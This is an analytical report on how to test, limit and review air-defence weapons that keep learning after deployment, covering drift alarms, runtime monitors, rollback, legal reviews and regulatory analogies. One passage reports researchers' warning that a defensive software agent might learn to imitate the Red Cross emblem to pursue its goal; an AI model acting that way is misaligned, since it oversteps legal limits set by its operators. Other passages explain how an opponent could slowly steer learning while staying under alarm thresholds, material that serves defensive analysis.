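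Red teams, whose members play the opponent, deliberately look for histories that would lead the system to behave badly. The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems recommends search methods in which the result of each test determines the next. The existing tools for automating this assume that testers already have an approved simulator, so red teams that use them will miss some of the problems that the simulator fails to reproduce. A red team testing a gun that learns has to spend simulated weeks teaching it, because a team that tries only to fool it once will miss errors that accumulate. If the team finds a way to mislead the gun, it has proved that a weakness exists. If it doesn't find one, that is weaker evidence that the gun is sound, since Nguyen and Nguyen's experiments showed that an attack with a low success rate can do much better once someone adapts it to the task.

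Formal verification is a mathematical proof that software has some property for every input in a stated range. According to the same guidebook, engineers can sometimes use formal methods to calculate bounds on a trained model's worst errors. A proof about one set of parameters does not cover the next set, so a proof that covered learning would have to be about the update rule. In the one-dimensional model, such a proof is easy. No accepted object can move the centre by more than 0.01, so 100 accepted objects can move it by at most 1, whatever they were and whoever sent them. Proving this requires no simulator or forecast of the traffic.

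Proving anything comparable about a network with millions of parameters is much harder, and such a proof, like the limits in bounded learning, could cover only what sensors measure. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems lists nine methods that can help test systems that learn in use, including adversarial and continuous testing. Formal verification is not on the list, but this may not be a deliberate judgement, because the department does not claim that the list is complete and recommends formal verification for the broader problem of test coverage.

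### When the gun's decisions change its own data

A simulator of a month at the base would have to include feedback loops, such as people reacting to the gun's shots. The theory of performative prediction covers models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, which makes the default more likely.

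In their notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. Retraining picks the parameters that would have done best on the data produced by the last version:

θ_next = the θ′ that minimizes the expected loss on D(θ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if small changes in the model cause sufficiently small changes in the data and the loss function is suitably bowl-shaped. If either condition fails, retraining may never converge. Neural networks usually lack such loss functions, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the model in a real gun would converge.

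Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, found conditions under which retraining settles even when the model strongly influences its own data. In the simplest version, part of what the system records does not depend on the model, and the rest is proportional to the model's last prediction. For one type of aircraft with threat score f, this becomes

f_next = (s + βf)/(1 + δ)

Here s is the part that does not depend on the model, β is the strength of the feedback, and δ is a penalty, chosen by the developers, that pulls scores towards zero. The score settles at s/(1 + δ − β) if β is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

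Suppose that one in ten aircraft of a certain type is hostile, so s = 0.1. The gun records most of what it shoots down as confirmed threats, so β = 0.8, and there is no penalty. A score that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.18, then 0.244, and eventually settles at 0.5. The score is then accurate in the sense that the system records half of these aircraft as threats, but it is five times the true share. Perdomo (2025) similarly concludes in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, however predictions influence the data, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable.

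In the model, two rounds of retraining are also enough to forecast where the score will settle. The score rises by 0.08 and then by 0.064, and the second increase divided by the first is the feedback strength, 0.8. From these figures, testers could calculate that the score was heading for 0.5 and stop the gun long before it got there. This is encouraging for defenders of bounded learning, although the two rounds have to take place in conditions like those of the field.

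The penalty can also help by putting threats in the right order. Suppose a second type of aircraft is hostile three times in ten, but the gun seldom shoots at it, so the feedback is only 0.2. Without a penalty, its score settles at 0.375, below the less dangerous type's 0.5. With δ = 1, its score settles at 0.17, above the less dangerous type's 0.08.

But s, the part of the record that does not depend on the model, is not necessarily hostility. If the software infers its labels from proxies that the enemy can stage, retraining can be stable and still produce a system that tracks those proxies instead of hostility.

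The forecast also depends on the assumption by Perdomo and colleagues that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. An enemy that changes its tactics can make this false. Hardt shows that when conditions change over time, two rounds of retraining are no longer enough to work out the feedback. If conditions can change arbitrarily, there may be no single stable point to forecast.

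One of Hardt's results holds even then, as long as the feedback stays weak enough relative to the penalty. Two copies of the system that start with different scores and face the same changing conditions become more alike over time. With a feedback strength of 0.8 and no penalty, only about 1% of the original difference is left after twenty rounds. This protects the system against a bad start, but it also means that the starting scores, which are what testers can measure before deployment, would have almost no influence on what the gun does after twenty nightly updates.

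Several guns that learn at the same time may also affect one another's data, for example if one gun drives courier traffic towards the next base. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reports that several learners that retrain simultaneously can also reach stable points, but again only under certain conditions.

A small experiment by US Navy researchers shows how far practice is from the forecast a reviewer would want. *Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a design for software meant to track activity on aircraft carrier decks and keep learning safely. The researchers tested the design on small images of digits, which they rotated further and further to imitate a changing environment. A classifier trained on rotations of up to 10 degrees was 100% accurate between 10 and 20 degrees, but only 22% accurate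 between 90 and 120.

Retraining during use kept accuracy up when the images changed slowly but made no significant difference when they changed quickly. The limit is hard to locate because the reported speeds overlap, at 10 degrees per step in the fast trials and 5 to 20 in the slow ones. The researchers used the system's confidence as a substitute for accuracy, which they note nobody can measure directly on live data because it has no labels.

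The design by Goodman and colleagues included a component to simulate likely future data and another to estimate when the system would fail. These are the components that would forecast a learning system's behaviour, and the researchers left evaluating both to future work.

### What defence testers recommend

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems calls learning during use "dynamic learning" and describes it as "not yet widespread". The department accepts that test results for such a system "provide only a snapshot" of its performance, and asks testers to evaluate how well the system adapts as well as how well it performs. It warns that a system that spends most of its time in ordinary situations may lose what it learned in training about rare but important ones. For example, a gun that detects thousands of gulls for every attack drone could become worse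 at recognizing the drones.

The risks of poor testing that the department lists include using an untrustworthy learning component, failing to use learning where it would have helped, and delays from excessive testing. The department does not conclude that armed forces should avoid learning systems, and suggests that trustworthy ones could have significant advantages over "static systems that behave predictably in response to enemy actions". Predictability is a weakness in that comparison because the enemy can exploit it. Reviewers would want a gun that its own side can predict and the enemy cannot, but that difference may not last if the enemy captures one and studies it.

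The Department of Defense manual on operational testing, in force since December 2024, requires testers to describe unexpected behaviour as a system learns from the data it encounters. Test plans must state when, how and how often models train, including during the tests. Testers must also include data poisoning when they examine how well a system survives attack. But the manual does not yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to other "advanced types of AI", because the test procedures for them are not mature. It would therefore exclude a gun that learned from the results of its own firing, though it would cover one that learned from labelled examples.

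These rules may soon change, as DOT&E wrote in March 2026 that it would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals with its partners. It also continues to support the standard statistical test plans that the Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems criticizes for overestimating predictability. DOT&E's support and the guidebook's criticism are compatible because such plans can still measure average performance, but testers would also need time and money to search separately for the worst cases.

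The Pentagon's testers may lack the means to evaluate weapons that keep changing. DOT&E's *Strategy Implementation Plan* aims to pioneer tests for weapons "built to change over time", but *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, January 2025) reported that the testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for evaluating major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI. For now, the manual lets each weapon's programme manager set the criteria that trigger new tests after fielding. One programme might therefore retest a gun that had changed its decision on 2% of inputs, while another might keep the same gun in service without a retest.

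## Whether limits on learning can keep the system within bounds

A targeting system that nobody retests will stay within what its reviewers approved only if something else limits what it learns. Several such limits exist, and engineers already use most of them in systems other than weapons. A few work no matter what an enemy does, but most depend on the enemy behaving roughly as the developers expected.

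### A prototype with most of the limits

The software that Goodman and colleagues designed for aircraft carrier decks combines most of these limits. Each classifier has an active set of parameters that keeps learning and a reserved set that rarely changes. The active set replaces the reserved set only if it meets safety and performance standards, the reserved set fails those standards or performs worse, and a human supervisor approves. Tests on a stored set of images show whether the software has forgotten anything, and a detector measures how much incoming images differ from the training data. A run-time monitor, which checks the system while it works, can alert people, trigger retraining or shut everything down.

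Operators can turn off the human approval requirement with a single setting. Armed forces using a similar design would be most tempted to do so when attacks come fastest.

In the trials with slowly rotating digits, the classifiers had trained on rotations of up to 20 degrees. The monitor raised an alarm for classifiers that did not keep learning and for those that replaced their old examples slowly. Classifiers that replaced them quickly kept working at rotations well outside the original range. These results favour adaptation, but each is an average of only three runs, and nobody was trying to mislead the classifiers. An opponent would also find the fast-replacing classifiers the easiest to steer.

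### Human approval of new categories

Under this limit, the system may record unfamiliar objects and group them, but the gun cannot fire at a group until a person approves it as a threat category. The commander then has a complete list of the categories in force, and the gun at the air base cannot start shooting at gliders overnight. The person deciding on approval can also use information the sensors lack, such as an intelligence report on who is flying the gliders.

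Approval applies only to changes that the software presents as new categories. If the existing category "hostile small drone" expands to include crop-sprayers, nobody gets a request to approve the change. The software would have to submit changes to existing categories too, in a form that people can judge, such as pictures of objects that the gun would now shoot at but would not have shot at the week before.

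Approvers also make mistakes, which matter more when most proposals are wrong. Suppose the system proposes 100 categories, of which ten are hostile, and the approvers accept those ten and reject 81 of the 90 harmless ones. Almost half of the approved categories, nine of 19, would still be harmless.

An approval can also go out of date. Homeland Security Newswire argues that certification may mean less as a weapon continues to learn. The same applies to a single category, because by June the gun may include targets in it that were not part of what someone approved in March.

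People who approve new threat categories need time, information and a working link to the gun. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct control, and British defence officials are considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose targets. A gun at a base can avoid jamming by using a cable, and approving a category once takes far less work than approving every shot. But officials who think the enemy will not wait for a human to choose each target may come to think it will not wait for a human to approve each new category either.

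### A fixed list of permitted targets

People can also give the gun a list of target types that learning cannot change. This works best if everything on the list is military by nature and looks unlike anything civilian. A fixed position can also help. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) reports that older air-defence weapons such as Phalanx raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns, partly because their static position restricts where they operate. The gun at the air base is also static, but civilian traffic comes near it.

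A list of permitted target types fixes the names of the types, but the learned software still decides which objects belong to each one. If the list permits attacks on a certain model of quadcopter, further learning can change which sensor readings the software classifies as that model. Developers could freeze the part of the software that recognizes the quadcopter, but then the system would not get any better at recognizing it.

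A list of targets does not restrict methods either. Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* (2025) describes a warning by researchers Jonathan Kwik and Adriaan Wiese that a software agent defending a military network might learn to imitate a protected symbol, such as the Red Cross emblem, so that attackers break off. The agent would be pursuing the goal people gave it by an unlawful method. The gun might similarly learn to wait until drones slow down at the edge of the town, where they are easier to hit but their wreckage falls on houses.

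### Learning that can only narrow the use of force

In 2018 Boothby, a specialist in weapons law, proposed that a weapon may learn to detect civilians and protected objects more reliably but must not learn to loosen the constraints that reflect targeting law. For cases in between, Boothby wanted tests to establish how the learning process is limited and whether every possible outcome would comply with the law.

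The strictest version of this rule is easy to write down. If A_t is the set of sensor readings at which the gun would fire on day t, the rule is

A_(t+1) ⊆ A_t

Every later set is then inside A_0, the set that the reviewers examined before deployment.

Engineers could keep the gun inside A_0 by freezing the original classifier and adding a second one that learns but can only veto shots. The gun fires if the original classifier reports a threat and the second does not object. No input can add anything to A_0, however deceptive it is, so reviewers would not need to forecast what the gun will encounter in order to know which readings it might fire at. An opponent with a method like Nguyen and Nguyen's might teach the gun to spare aircraft with a certain marking, but could not teach it to attack anything that the original classifier would have spared. (If the system can forget a veto, A_t can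 grow again, though never beyond A_0. The strict rule would make every veto permanent.)

Permanent vetoes could gradually disable the gun. If the enemy tricked it each night into adding a veto that covered 1% of the hostile drones it would still attack, then after thirty nights it would attack 74% of the hostile drones it would have attacked at the start, and after a year less than 3%.

Holding fire can also put people in danger. A drone may hit the base if the gun doesn't fire, or come down over the town if it fires late. The rule therefore has to treat the same aircraft in different places as different cases. Changes outside the software also matter. If the courier firm buys aircraft that resemble attack drones, A_0 stays the same but now includes civilian deliveries.

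The rule also prohibits a gun from learning to recognize a known attack drone in fog, an improvement many people would want, because the gun would then fire at foggy readings it used to ignore and A_t would grow. Developers could instead apply the rule to kinds of object, and forbid the gun to fire at any kind it did not fire at before. But the software has only the readings, so people would have to check whether the gun had followed the rule. There seems to be no public experiment on one-way learning in a targeting system that could show how often this problem would arise.

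### Filtering what the system learns from

A filter discards suspicious examples before the system learns from them. It might require two sensors to agree, reject objects that are very different from the stored examples, or cap how much the system can learn in one night.

A cap on how many objects the system learns from each night gives the firmest prediction. In the one-dimensional model, a shift of 3 takes at least 300 accepted objects. If the cap is two a night, the shift takes at least 150 nights, whether it comes from deliberate steering or a real change in the enemy's drones.

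Filtering by similarity is weaker against a patient opponent, since all 300 objects would pass the test. The same test would tend to discard the first few examples of a truly new drone, which the gun most needs to learn from.

The strictest filter admits only examples whose labels people have checked, for instance by inspecting wreckage. If the enemy attacks with thirty drones a month, wreckage can supply at most thirty examples, mostly from drones that the system already recognized and shot down. The filter would keep out many false labels, but the system would learn little about the drones it misses.

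### Retained tests and rollback

With rollback, the software tests each updated version on a stored set of labelled recordings and restores the previous parameters if the new version does worse. The recordings must predate the learning, because the outsider in Pawlak and colleagues' experiment spoiled new test images along with the training images. Rollback makes the gun more predictable on cases similar to the stored ones, but it provides no evidence about new cases, such as a courier aircraft that went into service last week.

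Developers also have to choose what to compare the update with. Suppose each night's version passes if it is at most half a percentage point less accurate than the previous night's. The gun could lose fifteen points in a month without failing a check. Comparing every version with the original prevents this.

Small faults can still get through. If the stored set contains 500 recordings of crop-sprayers and an update would make the system fire at one crop-sprayer in 200, there is about an 8% chance that the updated system will fire at none of the recordings and pass. Across thirty updates, each with a separate fault of that size, the chance that at least one would pass is 92%.

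A rollback has to restore the system's stored examples as well as its parameters. If the misleading examples stay in memory, the system may learn the same error from them at the next update. Rollback cannot undo a shot that the gun fired before anyone found the fault.

### Drift alarms

A drift alarm compares what the sensors record now with what they recorded during testing. If engineers check for a change every night and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty nights is 79%. People who get many false alarms may start to ignore the alarm.

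Newer methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often engineers look. Suppose that 10% of the objects near the base are normally unfamiliar to the gun, and that they appear independently of one another. The alarm keeps a score that starts at 1, doubles after each unfamiliar object and falls by a ninth after each familiar one. While nothing has changed, the expected multiplier is

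0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the score ever reaches 20 to 5%, and engineers can set the alarm at 20.

If the share of unfamiliar objects doubles from 10% to 20%, the score typically reaches 20 after about seventy objects, which is less than a day's traffic at a base that sees 200 objects a day. But if an opponent raises the share only to 12%, there is at least an 80% chance that the alarm never sounds. Engineers can make the alarm more sensitive to small changes, but it will then respond more slowly to large ones.

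Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, give a similar guarantee for barrier certificates, mathematical functions used to establish that a system is safe. Their monitor checks for evidence that the certificate no longer holds, but does not directly predict unsafe events. When they combined such monitors with a preset intervention, robot-control software had fewer unsafe runs. The checks took an average of 0.43 milliseconds per step, which is probably fast enough for use in a gun.

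The change an alarm should detect can also make the alarm unreliable. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a shift in inputs may invalidate the data engineers used to set a safety threshold, even if it does not make the system unsafe at once. An alarm can also fail to sound if it updates its record of normal traffic whenever the gun learns, because an enemy who changes the traffic slowly will shift both the gun's learning and the alarm's record together.

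### Monitors that restrict the gun

Some monitors can also block an action. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide run-time monitors by what they check: the operating conditions, how far an input differs from the training data, or whether the model is behaving oddly. They tested this scheme on software that detects runways as an aircraft lands. At the air base, such monitors could stop the gun from firing in thick fog, at unfamiliar craft, or when its threat scores fluctuate wildly. But unfamiliar craft are the main reason for letting the gun learn, so a monitor that blocked every shot at them would remove much of the benefit.

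Engineers who build learning robots often pair the learning software with a simpler, well-tested module that takes over if the learning software fails. *Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (2026) lists several such designs. These designs need a safe action to fall back on. A ground robot can often stop, but if the gun stops firing, the base loses its defence. If the gun returns to its original classifier, it is a frozen system again until someone decides it can resume learning.

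Time is another constraint. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), on robots and other machines that act in the physical world, warns that detecting an anomaly is useless if the response comes too late to intervene safely. A drone flying at 30 metres a second covers its last 600 metres in 20 seconds, so the monitor would usually have to act without a person. The paper also says that monitors can fail because of gaps in coverage, outdated information, wrong thresholds or too many alerts.

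It also suggests watching for gradual signs of trouble, such as a safety filter that intervenes more and more often. If the outer limit on the gun blocked two shots in the first week and forty in the fourth, with similar traffic, the gun's threat category would probably have changed, even though it had fired no forbidden shots. This count is easy to collect, and it is better evidence about what the gun has learned than a record of staying within the limit.

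According to *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on safety estimates for machine-learning components, monitors typically report whether a system has violated a constraint, not how likely it is to fail. A commander deciding whether to leave the gun on near a town needs to know that likelihood. Even a perfect monitor could enforce only what sensors can measure, as is true of the other limits in bounded learning.

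### Repeated weapons reviews

Many lawyers who accept weapons that learn want further legal reviews after deployment. But a weapons review should happen before a weapon is used. If reviewers check what a weapon has learned only once a month, it may already have been attacking for weeks under rules that nobody reviewed.

Some specialists in weapons law have proposed solving this problem by requiring each review to cover what the weapon does now and everything it could reasonably learn to do before the next review. The reviewers would have to be sufficiently confident that the weapon will not go beyond that.

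The condition also provides an answer to Lundgren and Wood. Reviewers would have to anticipate only what the gun could learn before the next review, rather than everything it might learn in its lifetime. They could also shorten that interval or slow the learning.

In the one-dimensional model, the condition determines how soon the next review must take place. Suppose no crop-sprayer has a reading below 3. The category extends 1 above its centre, so the gun will not fire on crop-sprayers as long as the centre stays below 2. The centre starts at 0, and each accepted object moves it by at most 0.01, so the gun can learn from almost 200 objects before a crop-sprayer is in danger. If it learns from no more than ten a night, the next review has to take place within about twenty nights.

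If the centre is at 1.5 at the second review, the remaining margin covers only about fifty objects, so the third review is due within about five nights. Reviews become more frequent as the gun approaches the limit.

The calculation does not cover new categories, which the step size does not limit. If the system could create them, reviewers could meet the condition only if a person had to approve each one. Real networks also rarely have such a simple bound on how much an update can change them.

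For each review, the team would need the gun's current parameters, the recordings it had learned from, a log of its updates and shots, and a way to simulate what it might learn next. Somebody would have to get this material out of a base that might be under attack. While the team worked, the gun would have to stop learning, or the previous review would have to cover that period too.

The table shows how many people a fleet of 200 guns would need if each review takes a lawyer, a test engineer and an analyst two days and staff work five days a week.

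| Arrangement | Longest interval | Reviews per day | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each gun learns separately, with its full margin left | 20 days | 10 | 84 |
| Each gun learns separately, with a quarter of its margin left | 5 days | 40 | 336 |
| All guns share one model, with steps 1/200 as large | 20 days | 1 every 20 days | 3 |

Sharing one model makes nearly all of the staff unnecessary, but only because the steps are so much smaller. With the original step size, 200 guns each supplying ten objects a night could use up the margin before the first night ended. The smaller steps also mean that 200 guns together would adapt no faster than one gun did alone. Three people reviewing one model would have to consider the traffic at 200 bases, which would probably take more than two days.

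The schedule could also depend on events. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, describes "continuous recertification", in which monitoring during use triggers a new safety evaluation when conditions change. Boulanin and Verbruggen described a similar idea for weapons in 2017, in which a system would report what it had learned so that its users could tell whether it needed another legal review. Reviewing a system only when something changed would save work at quiet bases. But an opponent who stayed below the alarm's threshold would also avoid triggering a review.

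Armed forces may not provide that much time and staff. Only a handful of states are known to review weapons regularly, even ordinary ones. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that armed forces are adopting AI faster than they can test and evaluate it. In the United States, a January 2026 Pentagon memo quoted in CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* calls for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers" to military use of AI. The memo does not necessarily mean weaker legal reviews, but officials would have difficulty getting eighty-four reviewers for one type of gun.

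### Approving changes in advance: medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA asks manufacturers to describe the changes they plan, how they will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects the changes will have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

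The FDA recommends that these plans include a limited number of changes, each specific enough for the manufacturer to test (Baumhardt, *Small Change*, 2025). Manufacturers must follow the plan exactly, and a change that falls outside it or fails its criteria needs a new application (Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The changes must also stay within the device's intended use.

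A plan for the gun might allow changes that improve its recognition of four named drones in fog, provided that people had checked the labels against wreckage and false alarms on a stored test set did not increase. The plan could not allow the gun to "learn new threats as they appear", because nobody can specify a test for a drone that has not yet been seen.

Few manufacturers use the scheme. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. The study could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. Of the existing plans, 72% reported all four elements the study looked for.

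The plans can cover changes that a device makes automatically as well as changes that engineers make by hand. But Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, reported that by November 2024 the FDA had not authorized any adaptive AI devices. Until then, advance approval had in practice meant approval of planned updates to devices that did not adapt by themselves. That may have changed in the two years since.

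The gun would be harder to regulate this way than most medical devices. Doctors can often check a diagnosis later, but shooting down a drone destroys the best evidence of what it was going to do. An enemy may also try to manipulate what the gun learns, which patients do not usually try to do with a scanner. Finally, a state reviews its own weapons, whereas the FDA is separate from the manufacturers whose plans it approves.

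### Approving changes in advance: EU law

The EU's AI Act allows for systems that keep changing, and its definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment". Under Article 43, a high-risk system that continues to learn does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment. A change that the provider did not plan counts as a "substantial modification" under Article 3(23) if it affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 15 also requires developers to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence what the system learns later.

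The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover the gun. It is still a useful comparison because its drafters also had to decide when a system that changes itself has become a different system. They made this depend largely on what the provider foresaw. Under the same rule, the gun's provider could plan for it to get better at recognising a named drone, but not for it to add a new category of glider.

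Providers can apply that rule only if they can trace the changes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It also reports that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on changes in behaviour during use.

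In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) cite an EU product liability rule that requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when judging whether it is defective. They argue more generally that an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so whoever deploys it cannot use that unpredictability to deny that the harm was foreseeable. If they are right, Matthias's responsibility gap is smaller in civil law than it first appears.

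### How much learning remains

Under the strictest version of every limit, the gun at the air base could still learn to track drones more accurately and to aim further ahead of fast ones, as long as another mechanism kept it from firing when wreckage might hit the town. It could learn vetoes, such as not firing at aircraft that fly back and forth over a field. It could also record unfamiliar craft, sort the recordings into groups and send them to people.

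The gun could not start attacking gliders, and under the strict one-way rule it could not even start attacking a known type of drone that it used to miss in fog. Both improvements would have to come through updates that people had checked. *Threat estimation systems*, a patent document, describes such an arrangement, in which a system's provider can retrain its network remotely to account for new types of threat. With these limits, the gun would learn very little by itself about what to attack, and its threat categories would be those of a frozen system that is updated often.

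The recordings could still shorten the time between the first appearance of a new drone and a checked update. Armed forces already have reasons to speed up that process. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) Capability* argues that defence forces should design their systems on the assumption that algorithms will keep improving. If people at the base could check an update in a day, the strict limits would delay the gun's adaptation by about one night each time.

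Looser limits on learning would be easier to justify on the barge in the empty sea, where the gun could add threat categories and widen old ones but fire only inside a fixed zone. To get the same protection at the air base, the authorities would have to ground crop-sprayers, couriers and hobbyists whenever the gun was on.

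## Whether a system that stops learning stays predictable

Under the strictest limits on learning, the gun at the air base is close to a frozen system that people update often. This is reassuring only if a frozen system stays predictable. Testers can record how a frozen system responds to an input and expect the same response months later, but its error rate can still rise sharply when the inputs change.

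### What freezing keeps fixed

A frozen gun applies the same rule f(x; θ) every night. How often it is wrong on night t also depends on what comes within range:

error rate = Σ p_t(x) e_t(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. Here p_t(x) is the share of that night's inputs that look like x, and e_t(x) is the probability that the gun's output for x is wrong. Freezing θ keeps the gun's output for each x the same, but events outside the gun can still change both p_t and e_t.

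Changes in p are sometimes easy to forecast. Suppose the gun misjudges 1% of objects in clear air and 20% in fog. If 5% of objects pass in fog, it misjudges about 2% overall. If 40% pass in fog during a foggy November, it misjudges 8.6%. Testers who had measured the error rate in both conditions could have predicted this increase from the weather records.

A change in e is harder to anticipate. Suppose nine in ten quadcopters of a certain model near the base are hostile, and the gun fires at all of them. The courier firm then buys so many of the same model that only three in ten are hostile. Wrong shots rise from 10% to 70% of all shots at that model, although the aircraft look the same and the gun still fires at all of them. Testing the gun would not have revealed the change, but asking the courier firm about its purchases might have.

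A system that has stopped learning can still respond differently to the same scene, because its behaviour depends on more than its learned parameters. In 1991 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system, which did no learning, became less accurate the longer it ran without a break. The Register (2004) reports that Army officials received Israeli data about the problem two weeks before a Scud missile struck Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The corrected software arrived the day after the strike. Changes in a camera's settings can also affect a system's response. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (Lenhard, Kels and Koch, 2026) describes a frozen detector that stopped detecting a drone after the image's contrast changed abruptly, apparently because the camera had adjusted itself. The drone was still visible in the footage.

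### Losses that researchers have measured

The evidence closest to the air base case comes from Ukraine. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) tested software that recognizes small drones by their sound. A detector from Zvook, the organisation that supplied the recordings, missed 6% of the small-drone clips recorded in winter and 40% of those recorded in combat zones the following spring. The share of its alarms that were false rose from about 1% to 18%, so the change would have endangered bystanders as well as the base. The researchers' own best design did better, but its miss rate still rose from 3% to 26%.

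The spring recordings differed from the winter ones in more than season. They came from new places and only from combat zones, while the winter ones included field tests, and the researchers had used the winter set to tune their models. The drones seem to have sounded much the same in both seasons, but the background noise had changed, so a frozen detector can get worse even if the enemy does nothing new.

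The winter results were also a poor guide to which version would do best in spring. When the researchers mixed extra background noise into the training clips, the model's F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, fell from 96.2% to 83.2% in winter but rose from 59.7% to 75.6% in spring. A team that chose its final version by the winter score would have rejected this change.

A change of location can reduce accuracy more than a change of season. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to distinguish 40 types of civilian vehicle in radar images from two uncluttered sites. It was right 96.8% of the time on other images from those sites, but 22.8% of the time at three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell partly because a network can learn to recognize the surroundings. When Shaya erased the vehicles, a network trained on the remaining background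 named the missing vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time at the familiar sites and 6.9% of the time at the new ones. Erasing the background instead raised accuracy at the new sites only to 30.8%, so most of the loss must have had other causes.

Software can use the same kind of shortcut with radio signals. In *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, Shulman (2026) re-examined public radio recordings of two drone models. Software scored 0.74 at telling the models apart when pieces of the same recording appeared in both the training and test data, but only 0.46, no better than guessing, when whole recordings were held back for the test. These figures are rough because the dataset has only four recordings of each model.

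In Shulman's experiment, the first score was too high because the software had learned to recognize the recording, and nothing drifted afterward. Some of what looks like decay in frozen systems is therefore the result of bad testing that becomes apparent in the field. This partly supports the case for frozen systems, since better tests would have found the fault before anyone used the software.

Replacing a part, such as a camera, can also change how well a system detects targets. Lenhard and colleagues used footage from two infrared cameras that had filmed the same flights, and scored detectors from 0 to 1 on how well they found the drones. A detector trained on the first camera's footage scored 0.625 on that camera and 0.459 on the second. A detector trained on the second camera's footage scored 0.690 on that camera and 0.614 on the first. The first detector's score fell by more than twice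 as much as the second's, although the cameras' different fields of view may explain some of it. On the first camera's footage, detectors trained on two entirely different collections did better than the one trained on that camera. Engineers who replaced the gun's camera could not safely assume that detection would get worse, or predict how much it would change.

An enemy can also reduce a detector's performance on purpose, for example by camouflaging vehicles. Researchers at the Dutch institute TNO trained a detector on photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 86.6 out of 100 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, nets or special coverings. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were still easy to see, but the detector had difficulty telling one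 type from another, which a gun with a fixed list of permitted targets would have to do.

Liu and colleagues point out that changes in hardware and firmware also keep producing new drones. An ordinary frozen classifier can only mislabel them, and whether the gun fires depends on which wrong label the classifier assigns.

The case for adaptation depends on how fast a frozen system loses accuracy. These experiments compare one set of recordings with another, so they show how much accuracy such a system can lose but provide little evidence about the rate.

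### Two aircraft that met the criteria for missiles

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The system used preset threat categories and did not learn in the field.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry's findings. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an electronic "friend or foe" query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, were "very broad" because they had to cover the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had a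 fault that the crew did not know about, and the Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, but their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command also found that they had followed existing procedures.

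Patriot's behaviour that night was predictable. Anyone who knew the criteria, the approach route and the fault could have worked out that the computer would label the Tornado a missile. The inquiry found that the people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. They failed to foresee the effects of a system whose behaviour was fixed. (The crew launched the missile themselves, so Patriot was not working as an autonomous weapon in this case. Human approval did not prevent the mistake.)

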